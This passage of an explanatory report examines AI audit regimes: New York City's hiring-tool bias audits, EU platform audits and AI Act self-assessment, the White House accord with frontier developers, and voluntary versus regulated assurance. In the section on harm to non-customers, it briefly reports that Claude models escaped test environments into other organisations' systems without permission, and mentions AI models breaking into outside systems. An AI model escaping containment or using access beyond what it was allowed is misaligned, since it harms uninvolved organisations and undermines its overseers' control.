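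The government considered three ways to improve quality:

- Professional certification or registration would show that an individual auditor has the necessary skills and qualifications. It depends on training that barely exists yet.
- Certification of methods would show that a firm carries out a bias audit, for example, in a consistent way. This could be slow and expensive, and might fix a method in place before experts agree that it works. Certification of cyber-security products takes an average of six months to a year.
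- Accreditation would cover a whole firm, but there are still few AI standards on which to base it.

The government preferred the professional route for the near term and judged the market too immature for the other two. It planned a consortium that would spend its first year on a voluntary code of ethics, a description of the skills auditors need and a list of the information they should receive. A certification or registration scheme could follow, perhaps starting with auditors. The government also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods, with applications due to open in spring 2026.

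The four barriers do not include auditors' financial dependence on their clients, and none of the three routes would change who chooses or pays auditors. Better training should still help, since factory auditors with more recorded training reported more violations. Professional registration could also give individual auditors a reason to resist a client, but only if they could lose their registration for a false report, a risk that a voluntary code of ethics does not create.

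## What has happened where the law requires outside checks?

A company that expects a bad result can stay out of a voluntary audit scheme. Some governments have therefore made audits compulsory, first for hiring tools in New York City and then for the largest online platforms in the EU. The EU's AI Act covers many more AI systems but lets most providers assess their own systems.

### New York City's impact ratios

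New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), it was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. If the retailer uses its CV screener to hire for an office in New York, it must have an independent auditor test the screener every year, publish a summary of the results on its website, and tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

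The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out what the auditor must calculate. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom the tool puts through to the next stage. The impact ratio compares that rate with the most successful group's:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

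In an example from *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women are selected, so the impact ratio for women is 0.40 / 0.50, or 0.80. That just meets the American 80% rule of thumb, though Local Law 144 sets no minimum.

The auditor must calculate impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for each combination of the two. These ratios would show the fault in the certified provider's screener, which had an impact ratio of only 0.64 for ethnic minority women.

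Ratios for small groups are unreliable. In one of the city's own examples, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, which gives a ratio of 0.79. Selecting one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90. Auditors may therefore leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as long as they explain why and report the group's numbers. This gives the smallest groups the least protection. In the audits that Wright and colleagues collected, 20% of the ratios were missing for this reason, and most of those were for Indigenous groups.

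Many tools score applicants and leave the employer to choose the pass mark. For these tools, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median, which can be a poor guide to who gets an interview. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 500 of each score above the median. The published ratio is 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the top 200 applicants, and 150 of them are men, it selects 15% of the men and 5% of the women. The ratio between those rates is 0.33, which nobody is required to publish.

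### Employers who decide that the law does not apply

The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. If the retailer gives the screener's score 40% of the weight, and experience and a recruiter's opinion 30% each, the law applies. If it changes the weights to a third each, it can argue that the law no longer applies, although the software and the applicants are the same. Outsiders cannot see the weights, and the law gives them no formal way to challenge the retailer's decision.

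In late 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for audits and notices from 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each, as a determined job seeker might. The students and a follow-up survey found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Among the 267 employers with New York vacancies at the time, there were 14 audit reports, a similar rate. Most of the employers sampled hire Cornell University graduates, so the rate may differ for warehouse or shop work.

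These figures don't show how many employers broke the law. An employer with no published audit might use no hiring software, have decided its software falls outside the law, or be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it had stopped using such tools for New York jobs.

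Employers also have a financial reason not to publish their audits. The maximum penalty is $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing one. A company that publishes a low ratio gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue it for discrimination, and a lawsuit could cost much more than the penalty. In a companion study, auditors said that some clients had paid for an audit and then not published it, and that many hiring tools, perhaps most, had ratios below 0.80. Yet only 9 of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues found in published reports were that low. Selective publication would produce this pattern, but the figures don't prove that it did.

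### What the published audits are worth

Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, and 53% of the 116 audits contained at least one ratio below 0.80. This conflicts less with the earlier finding than it appears to, because the reports in the earlier sample contained about 30 ratios each. If 2.3% of ratios are low and the low ones are spread randomly across reports, about half of all reports with 30 ratios will contain at least one low ratio.

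Missing data is a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their sex or race, and sometimes most had not. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If a tool selected s of the n applicants known to belong to a group, and x applicants are unknown, the group's true selection rate must lie in this range:

s / (n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (n + x)

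In the earlier example, the tool selected 40 of 100 women. If another 50 applicants of unknown sex were all women and the tool rejected them all, the women's rate would be 40/150, or 27%. If it selected them all, the rate would be 90/150, or 60%. With the men's rate still at 50%, the women's impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.53 to 1.20. In the real audits, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.80 under the worst-case assumption. If the unknown applicants had the same mix of sex and race as the known ones, that figure would fall to 28%.

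Auditors may use invented "test data" when an employer has too few real applicants, and 16% of the reports relied on it. Some auditors used software that generated applicants' scores at random, and others used data in which every group had the same selection rate. Such an audit can produce a published table of reassuring ratios without showing anything about how the tool treats people. The city has set no requirements for test data, according to the department's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023).

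Employers may pool their data with other users of the same tool, even if they hire for different kinds of job. A retailer could therefore publish a good ratio based mostly on a bank's applicants. The rules leave much of this to the auditor's judgement, including what access to seek and what evidence to collect (Cen and Alur, 2024, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*).

### A regulator that waited for complaints

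The city department that enforces the law mostly relied on complaints. It asks people who complain for the tool's name and type. Applicants usually learn these only from the notice that the law requires employers to send, so employers that ignore the law altogether are the hardest to complain about.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". The Comptroller's staff had phoned the city's helpline posing as complainants, and 75% of their calls never reached the department that enforces the law, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The helpline told one caller to complain to the employer. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations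 in the same material.

All 32 companies in the review had published an audit, so it missed employers that had published nothing, which could include the worst offenders.

The department's commissioner at the time had told the city council that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no extra money for the job (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). After the Comptroller's report, the department accepted ten of the 13 recommendations and part of another. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that it refused to set up a process for finding violations without waiting for a complaint. They work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement.

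Enforcement may be getting stricter. A new commissioner has more staff and a new research division, and has made algorithmic decision-making a priority, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). The extra staff could find employers that skip the audit, but they would still have to prove how much weight each employer gives its tool. Wright and colleagues suggest a simpler rule covering any tool that scores or ranks applicants, however the employer says it uses the result.

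### Yearly audits of the largest platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) is much clearer about who is covered. The European Commission designates platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and under Article 37 each must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The audit covers the company's duties under the DSA, including those on the recommender systems that determine what users see.

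The law also requires the platform to let auditors see all relevant data and enter its premises. To help keep the auditor independent, it bars the auditor from having sold the platform other services related to the audit in the previous year, and from working for a fee that depends on the result. But the platform still chooses and pays the auditor. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) examines first-round reports by EY on Facebook and Instagram and by KPMG on TikTok. *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) cites EY's reports on Google's services, Pinterest and Snapchat. A few large firms therefore did much of the auditing.

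According to the text quoted in *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023), the auditor must give one of three opinions: "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If the opinion is anything other than "positive", the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timetable. The platform then has a month to explain how it will carry out the measures or why it will not.

Auditors work to reasonable assurance, the higher of the two levels that accountants use. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) describes three risks that auditors were to consider under the Commission's draft rules. Inherent risk is the chance that the platform's activities lead to a breach, control risk is the chance that the platform's own checks miss it, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor misses it too. The standard accounting model multiplies these risks, so if inherent risk is 40%, control risk 50%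 and detection risk 25%, the chance that a breach occurs and nobody notices is 5%. An auditor who finds that the platform's own checks are weak must therefore test more to keep the overall risk down.

The first reports came out in late 2024, and negative overall opinions were common. These opinions are less damning than they sound, because a negative finding on one duty makes the overall opinion negative. If a platform has 50 separate duties and a 97% chance of meeting each, it has only a 22% chance of meeting them all (0.97⁵⁰). A fairly careful company will therefore usually get a negative opinion, as will a careless one. Readers learn much more from the findings on each duty.

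Some of those duties are easy to check. A platform must offer at least one version of its feed that does not rely on profiling the user, and an auditor can check whether the option exists and works. Other duties are vague. Platforms must assess "systemic risks", such as harm to elections or to children's wellbeing, and take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against them, but the law does not specify how much harm is acceptable.

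Auditors often dealt with this by using definitions and benchmarks that the platform had chosen. If a platform sets itself 14 days to answer users' complaints, its auditor can check whether it meets that deadline, but not whether 14 days is reasonable. The audit then has the same weakness as a company's own policy, even though the auditor comes from outside. Some auditors also gave no conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating. They understandably wanted to avoid contradicting the regulator, but this gave readers little help with the duties that were most in doubt.

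Auditors could gather better evidence on some of these questions. *Doing Audits Right?* discusses sampling and legal analysis of content. An auditor could take a random sample of posts, ask lawyers which are illegal, and compare the result with the platform's estimate. This would be slow, and lawyers would disagree about some posts, but the auditor would no longer rely on the platform's figures.

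The Commission receives every audit report and can use it as evidence, but its early cases did not depend on the audits. It had already opened investigations into X, TikTok, AliExpress, Meta and Temu when the first reports came out, though the audits may have helped officials decide what to ask next. Its first fine under the DSA, €120 million against X in December 2025, came from an investigation that began in December 2023, parts of which continued after the fine.

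Britain's Online Safety Act gives the regulator, Ofcom, a more direct role. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) explains that Ofcom can require a report from a "skilled person" when it suspects that a company is breaking the rules or wants to understand a particular risk. This lets Ofcom get answers to its own questions, but companies that attract no suspicion may go without an outside check.

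### Self-assessment under the AI Act

The AI Act requires a conformity assessment before a provider puts a high-risk system on the EU market. For most uses the Act lists as high-risk, including hiring, education and access to essential services, the provider carries out the assessment itself, and no outsider has to test the system first. The CV screener's provider would check its quality management system and technical documents against the Act, including the rules on data, accuracy and human oversight (Article 14). It would then sign a declaration and add the CE mark, the symbol that a product meets EU rules.

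Outside assessment is compulsory in fewer cases. It is carried out by a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated to assess products under EU law.

| Type of high-risk system | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Hiring, education, credit, migration and most other listed uses | The provider |
| Biometrics, where the provider has fully applied harmonised standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
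| Biometrics, where such standards do not exist or the provider has not fully applied them | A notified body, or a public authority for some police and migration systems |
| AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices and lifts | Whoever those rules require, often a notified body |

The Act's preamble explains that legislators limited outside assessment "at least in an initial phase" because existing certifiers knew about product safety but had little experience of AI's other risks. The Commission can later extend outside assessment to the other listed uses, but must consider whether there are enough notified bodies to do the work. The shortage is an obstacle because sending every hiring tool to a handful of certifiers would cause long queues or hurried checks. However, self-assessment gives certifiers little reason to develop the missing expertise. The PIP case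 also shows that a notified body can miss a fraud.

The AI Act defines its scope better than New York's law does. A provider can argue that a listed system is not high-risk because it performs only a narrow task or does not materially influence decisions. But a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, so the screener's provider could not avoid that classification by telling customers to give the score less weight.

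None of these duties applies yet. Legislators postponed them in 2026, and the amendments took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The rules for the listed uses will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Those for AI in regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). One reason for the delay was that the harmonised standards were late, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

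Systems already on the market by those dates generally have to comply only if their design later changes significantly. A provider could therefore launch its screener in November 2027 and avoid the assessment as long as it makes no major design change. This gives providers a reason to release products early and then avoid major redesigns, even ones that would make the products fairer.

The amendments extend the legal basis for using personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). This may help with one problem that weakened New York's audits. A provider that can lawfully use data on applicants' ethnicity can more easily compare ethnic groups, if applicants are willing to provide it.

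### American laws that lost their audits

An earlier draft of California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier developers, would have made the largest developers hire an independent auditor every year from 2030 to check whether they were following their own safety rules. Legislators removed this requirement before passing the bill. The final law requires these developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they use outside assessors. They must also report how far such assessors were involved in evaluating each new frontier model, though a developer that used none can comply by saying so.

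New York State's RAISE Act, as first proposed in early 2025, would also have required a yearly independent audit, but legislators dropped the requirement before they passed the bill that June. The governor signed it in December, after agreeing changes that brought it closer to California's law. Under both laws, the state can fine a developer for false statements about its safety practices. This makes published promises more credible, but officials will have trouble spotting a false statement if no outsider has compared it with the company's records.

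The shortage of qualified auditors was an argument for delay, but California's draft had already allowed more than four years. Connecticut has also left bias audits out of its new hiring law, although the law draws on New York City's, according to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). The Connecticut law takes effect in October 2027 and requires employers to tell people about hiring tools. Courts may take anti-bias testing into account in discrimination cases, which gives employers some reason to test voluntarily.

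### How the three regimes compare

| | Local Law 144 | DSA, Article 37 | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must be audited? | Employers whose tool carries the most weight or overrules other factors | Platforms the Commission designates, with 45 million or more monthly EU users | Providers of high-risk systems, though most assess themselves |
| Against what? | Impact ratios, with no pass mark | The DSA's duties, some of them vague | The Act's requirements, with harmonised standards as they become available |
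| With what access? | Whatever the auditor can obtain | All relevant data and premises | Full access for a provider assessing itself; documents and, where necessary, data and models for a notified body |
| Who reads the result? | Anyone who finds the summary on the employer's website | The Commission, national regulators and, with redactions, the public | Mainly the provider, and authorities that ask for the documents |
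| What follows a bad one? | Nothing under this law, though other laws ban discrimination | A plan to fix the problem or a reason for refusing; fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover for breaches | The provider may not sell the system until it complies; fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher for large companies |

New York chose a measure that anyone can recalculate, but let employers decide whether to be measured and attached no consequence to the result. The DSA has a clear scope, strong access and large fines, but its auditors often had only the platform's own standards to judge it by. Of the three, only the AI Act can keep a bad product off the market, but for most systems the company that wants to sell the product first decides whether to withhold it.

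The three laws would treat the screener that disadvantages ethnic minority women differently. In New York, applicants could read the 0.64 ratio if the retailer accepted that the law applied and published the audit. The retailer could keep using the tool unless someone brought a discrimination case. Under the AI Act, the provider would have to look for bias and correct it before selling the screener, but it might never compare combinations of sex and ethnicity. No outside assessor would have to check. The DSA would not apply, because the screener is not a large online platform.

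## Could voluntary independent audit take the place of regulation?

Laws that require outside checks have had a poor start. Few New York employers published a bias audit, the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems, and legislators in California and New York State removed compulsory audits of frontier developers from their bills before passing them. Governments could respond by writing better laws, or they could leave audits to companies instead of requiring them by law, which is close to what the United States government is trying with frontier developers.

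### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also known as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. "Super intelligence" here means AI in general, because Trump prefers that name (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

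Mascellino (2026) sets out the four commitments in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company should have:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and that stop them from hacking into other systems
- an internal team that checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work
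- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced any means of enforcing it, so a company that breaks the accord faces no penalty under it. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump said a committee of about ten people would oversee it. They add that the companies were already taking some of the accord's steps or had promised to. Several of the six had made the voluntary commitments of 2023, which were also vague and had no monitoring.

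The accord itself contained no dates. The companies agreed some with the administration's AI task force on 3 December, according to Stan.

| What each company agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up a team of its own to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Appoint an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a roadmap for its technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
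| Adopt minimum standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Hold a first board committee meeting to review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The last of these is only an aim in the White House's wording, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. No deadline covers finishing an audit or releasing a public report. The order of the dates is also awkward, because companies must hire their auditors a month before they need to have any standards for the auditors to check. An auditor could spend that month planning, but one that spends it helping to write the standards will later have to judge its own advice.

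Desai points out that the accord has a larger gap, as it does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. In *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a Federal News Network commentary, another working auditor also calls for rules and argues that they would protect careful auditors from cheaper rivals. Both critics work for firms that sell audits and would gain from rules that kept weaker competitors out, but this does not make them wrong about the gap. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, wants to go further and rely on legal liability and regulation.

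### What private auditors might do better

The first argument for leaving the job to private auditors is that they can more easily develop the skills it requires. Trump told reporters that it is "very hard" for an outsider to get into these models because they are complex. Governments do struggle with this. The New York City department that enforces the hiring law admitted that it was no expert in AI. Audit firms can pay more than a city government, specialise in one kind of system, and learn from one client what to look for in the next.

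This is a good argument against having civil servants do all the testing, but a weaker one for making the testing optional, since a government can require an audit without carrying it out. New York and the EU both did this, and their difficulties came mostly from how they defined the criteria and the duty to be audited, not from using private auditors.

Private schemes can also change faster than laws. In September the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said that advances in technology had made an earlier House report on AI obsolete. The accord's deadlines all fall within about four months of the signing, while the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 and its rules for hiring tools will not apply until December 2027. But the six companies agreed quickly partly because they left out the questions that take longest to settle, such as what counts as a pass. The EU's standards committees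 have spent years on those questions, and the companies' auditors will have to answer them too.

An audit firm can also work across borders, examining a developer's offices in three countries and writing one report for customers in thirty, whereas an American regulator has little power over a developer in Paris or Hangzhou. For now this is mostly a possibility, because all six signatories are American. Laws can also apply abroad. The AI Act covers foreign companies that sell in the EU, so a Chinese provider of a CV screener would have to comply or give up its European customers.

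Finally, companies may want audits because customers, investors and insurers demand them. Electrical safety offers an encouraging precedent. In 1894 American insurers backed a new laboratory, now called UL, to test electrical equipment. They wanted strict tests because faulty wiring was setting fire to buildings they had insured. Many American shops still won't stock an appliance without a mark from UL or one of its rivals. But the law helps even here, because American electrical codes often require equipment that such a laboratory has tested.

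The vice president also prefers working with AI companies to regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers the accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but one that leaves other questions open. There is also some evidence that developers can restrain themselves. The day before the signing, OpenAI halted the release of a new model over safety concerns, although no auditor or regulator had ordered it to. But it did so under heavy public pressure, after a series of incidents in which AI models had broken into other organisations' systems.

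### Would refusing an audit give a bad company away?

A voluntary scheme is of little use if the companies that most need an audit decline it. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately worked out a reply in 1981. If buyers know that an honest audit is available, they will assume the worst of any company that refuses one. Every company except the worst then has a reason to accept.

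Suppose ten providers sell CV screeners to retailers, and the screeners are worth £10,000, £20,000 and so on up to £100,000. Retailers can't tell which is which without an audit, and audits are free. The average screener is worth £55,000, so retailers will pay that much for an unaudited one. The five best providers can get more by proving their quality, so they ask for an audit. The other five screeners are worth only £30,000 on average, so the providers with screeners worth £40,000 and £50,000 now want an audit too. This continues until only the worst provider is unaudited, and retailers can infer that its screener is worth £10,000.

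The argument is much weaker if audits cost money or buyers read nothing into silence.

| Cost of an audit | What retailers assume about an unaudited screener | Providers that decline |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | That its provider has something to hide | The worst 1 |
| £20,000 | That its provider has something to hide | The worst 5 |
| £20,000 | That it is as good as the average of all ten | The worst 7 |

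In the second row, the provider of a £50,000 screener would have £30,000 left after paying for the audit, no more than it would get by selling the screener unaudited. In the third row, retailers will pay £55,000 for any unaudited screener, so an audit is worth buying only if the provider's screener is worth more than £75,000.

The last row is probably closest to how ordinary consumers behave. Pfeuffer's participants rated products without a trustworthiness label about the same as those with an intermediate one. A large company's buyers may be more suspicious, especially if they can ask each supplier why it has no audit. But the example also assumes that buyers care about whatever the audit measures. A retailer will pay more for a screener that finds good recruits, but perhaps not for one that treats unsuccessful applicants fairly.

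The accord did better than one would expect from this objection. xAI signed despite getting an F in the Future of Life Institute's July index. Of the nine companies in that index, only Mistral, which is French, and three Chinese developers did not sign. But the six signatories signed at a meeting with the president, who has a great deal of power over their business, and not because customers had noticed who lacked an audit. That is evidence that a government can persuade companies to make a promise, but weaker evidence of what a market would do without government involvement.

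### Harm to people who are not customers

Even when customers are well informed, a market protects them before it protects anyone else. Mascellino reports that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which its Claude models got out of a test environment and into other organisations' systems without permission. Those organisations had no part in the tests and no say in how Anthropic ran them. Rejected job applicants are in a similar position, because the retailer chose the screener.

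Supporters of voluntary audit can reply that insurers solve this problem. If a company has to compensate the people it harms, its insurer will want to prevent the harm, whoever suffers it. But an insurer cares only about the harm that its client will have to pay for. If H is the total harm and k is the share of it that victims recover, the insurer has a reason to insist on a precaution only when:

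cost of the precaution < k × H

Suppose a screener wrongly rejects 500 applicants a year and each loses £2,000, so their total loss, H, is £1 million. Few find out why they were rejected, and together they recover 2% of their losses, or £20,000. The insurer then has no reason to insist on a £50,000 repair, although the repair would save applicants 20 times its cost. If they recovered 10%, the insurer would expect to pay £100,000 and would want the repair.

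The share that victims recover depends on the law. Private pressure is therefore strongest where people can sue successfully, which makes it a poor argument for less law. Investors' concerns also seem to depend on the law. Anthropic warned in its share prospectus that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims", and OpenAI faces a class action over a breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Duball. Investors in both companies have a financial reason to care about such incidents because courts might make the companies pay.

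The calculation fails altogether for the largest risks. A developer cannot pay out more than it owns, and an insurer normally caps its cover. An insurer with a £1 billion cap has the same financial exposure to a £1 billion disaster as to a £1 trillion one. If a model helped someone start an epidemic, most of the cost would fall on people whom neither the developer nor the insurer could compensate.

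### What an auditor can do about a bad result

A private auditor sees only what its contract allows and has no power to punish. Its main leverage is publicity. It can decline to give an opinion, resign, or disclose that the company withheld evidence, as METR's agreement with Anthropic allowed it to do in November. This could be quite effective against a company whose shareholders are easily worried. It is less effective if the company has kept the right to block publication or has no shareholders to worry, and the company can choose a more lenient auditor the next year.

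Trump told reporters that the companies are "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The best precedent for such peer policing is in nuclear power. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, American electricity companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends teams of experts, many from rival plants, to inspect each reactor. Its inspectors know the work well, and many people in the industry credit them with making plants safer.

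But the institute had criticised one plant, Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, for years, and its owner had not fixed the problems. The government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission finally ordered the plant to shut in 1987, after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. Peer pressure should also have been easier to apply in that industry than in AI. Most electricity companies had their own territories and hardly competed, and they knew that another accident anywhere could close them all. An AI developer may fear that an accident at a rival will bring in strict rules for everyone, but it also gains customers whenever a safety problem delays that rival's next model.

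Information alone does not always change what a company does. In Gujarat, honest audits cut pollution mainly at the plants with most to fear from the regulator. According to a New York Times report that Duball cites, OpenAI's staff raised concerns about its models' cyber security months before the Hugging Face breach, and the company ignored those concerns. Under the accord, an auditor who heard the same concerns could take them to a committee of the board, which would be an improvement because a board can overrule managers. But if the board also decided to carry on, the accord would give nobody outside the company the authority to stop it.

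A company's public promise can still acquire some legal force. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale advises clients to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check that these match their statements to Congress and regulators. Companies that follow this advice may well promise less.

### Who decides what counts as a pass

The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices for AI safety. They know more than anyone about how their models fail, and some may want demanding standards. A developer that already tests thoroughly would lose little under a strict rule and could embarrass a rival that failed to meet it.

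If every company has to agree to a voluntary standard, it can be no stricter than the least willing company will accept. Suppose the six companies are discussing how long to give an auditor to test a model before its release, and the longest each will accept is 60, 40, 20, 10, 5 and 2 days. The longest period all six will accept is two days. A majority could set a longer one, but the companies that lost the vote could leave, and that threat pulls the standard down towards what the least willing member can easily pass. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing" for a related reason, that the companies' intentions may not match the public's interest (Rugaber and colleagues).

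The chemical industry's experience suggests this is a real danger. American chemical companies launched a safety and environmental programme called Responsible Care after a leak from a pesticide plant killed thousands in Bhopal, India, in 1984. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox found that the programme's members improved their environmental record more slowly than companies that had not joined. The programme did not then require outside audits and had no real way to punish members.

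Responsible Care may be too pessimistic a comparison, because the accord includes outside auditors. In Potoski and Prakash's study, factories with an ISO 14001 certificate, which requires an outside audit, cut their emissions more than others. However, those factories were all also subject to the Clean Air Act. The study is therefore good evidence that a voluntary audit can add something to a law, but it cannot show that such an audit would have worked without one.

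### Does a voluntary scheme keep stricter laws away?

Legislators may feel less need to act when an industry can point to its own audits, which gives companies a reason to set up a scheme that looks serious but costs little. Duball calls the accord a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump continues to oppose.

It is hard to show that the accord has prevented any law. Congress was already deadlocked in September, so without the voluntary promise there would probably still have been no federal rule. The signatories also accepted in the text that turning the four steps into law "over time" may make sense, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the accord "a start". A scheme like this could even make legislation easier by giving legislators a tested procedure to copy and auditors who know how to carry it out.

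This question became a practical one in November, when Democrats won both houses of Congress. WilmerHale expects AI to top the agenda in January, with closer scrutiny of how developers test models and monitor them after release. By the firm's count, Democrats have 256 seats in the House and 55 in the Senate, short of the 290 and 67 votes needed to override a presidential veto, so a law that Trump opposed would need substantial Republican support. Wavering legislators could cite the accord as a reason to wait, particularly if the companies meet their first deadlines. Those deadlines are easy to meet, because a company can form a team and sign a contract with an auditor before anyone has examined a model.

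### Government tests that are also voluntary

Under an executive order of 2 June 2026, the American government can also test a developer's models before release, but only if the developer agrees.

Government testers have some advantages over a hired auditor. They do not depend on the developer's fees, so they can report a dangerous result without losing a client. They may also have access to secret intelligence about weapons or foreign hackers, which would help them judge whether a model's answers are dangerous. But they answer to politicians. WilmerHale expects Congress to ask how changes of leadership and staff have affected the capacity and independence of the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, the government body for AI evaluation and standards. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and the government has since renamed it twice.

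The two checks could catch different problems at a developer that accepts both, but they have no effect on one that refuses both. A company that wants to hide something from its auditor would presumably hide it from the government too.

### What the public prefers

In the Melbourne survey of 47 countries, 70% of respondents said that AI needs regulation. More of them supported co-regulation, in which government and industry share the work, than governance by industry alone.

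The survey ended in January 2025, long before the accord, and covered AI in general, so it does not measure what people think of this scheme. Few respondents knew of any existing AI law, and they could ask for regulation without considering what it might cost or how badly a government might enforce it. Their answers are therefore better evidence of whom people trust than of which system would work.

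Even so, they matter to companies that hope to earn trust through voluntary audits. In the same survey, independent assurance reassured fewer people than laws, regulations or policies. The public may be more likely to believe a developer's auditor if the audit is backed by law.

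## How can independent assurance and regulation be combined?

A law can support private auditing without making officials do the testing. A government might license auditors and require companies to hire one, give audited companies some protection in court, or refuse to buy unaudited AI systems. Insurers can also make an audit a condition of cover.

### Private regulators with public targets

The most ambitious design is a regulatory market, proposed in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic. The government sets an outcome, such as a limit on discrimination in hiring, and licenses private regulators that can show their methods achieve it. Companies must buy regulation from a licensed regulator of their choice. That regulator can write detailed rules, monitor its clients and penalise those that break the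 rules, as Hadfield and Clark explain in *Regulatory Markets* (2023).

For the CV screener, one private regulator might run its own test CVs through the tool every quarter, while another might connect software to it and monitor the pass rates every day. The provider would choose whichever was cheaper and easier for it. Officials could sample real hiring decisions made with tools from each regulator's clients, and withdraw the licence of any regulator whose clients kept exceeding the limit, without having to decide which method was better.

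Clark and Hadfield argue that private regulators would not compete on quality, because each must achieve the government's outcomes to keep its licence. Competition should therefore produce cheaper and cleverer ways of reaching the same target. A government that voters can remove would set that target, which is an advantage over a standards committee or a provider that chooses its own.

The design works only if the government can observe outcomes. This is feasible in hiring, where one tool may score thousands of people a year, but much harder for rare disasters. Suppose each client of a strict private regulator has a 0.2% chance of causing a disaster in any year, and each client of a lax one has a 2% chance. If each regulator has three clients for five years, the strict one has a 97% chance of a clean record and the lax one 74%. The government would usually see two clean records and have no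 grounds for revoking either licence. For the most dangerous systems, it would have to judge the regulators' work directly, which the design was meant to make unnecessary.

### How the idea reached legislation

California's SB 813 originally proposed a similar but voluntary scheme in 2025. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the state's Attorney General would have designated private bodies to certify AI products, and certified products would have gained legal protection. Fathom, an organisation that campaigns for this kind of oversight, sponsored the bill and estimated that only a handful of organisations, including itself, had the expertise to qualify.

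By June 2026 the bill instead proposed a seven-member state commission to write AI safety standards. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about health care, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). The version Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September has no commission.

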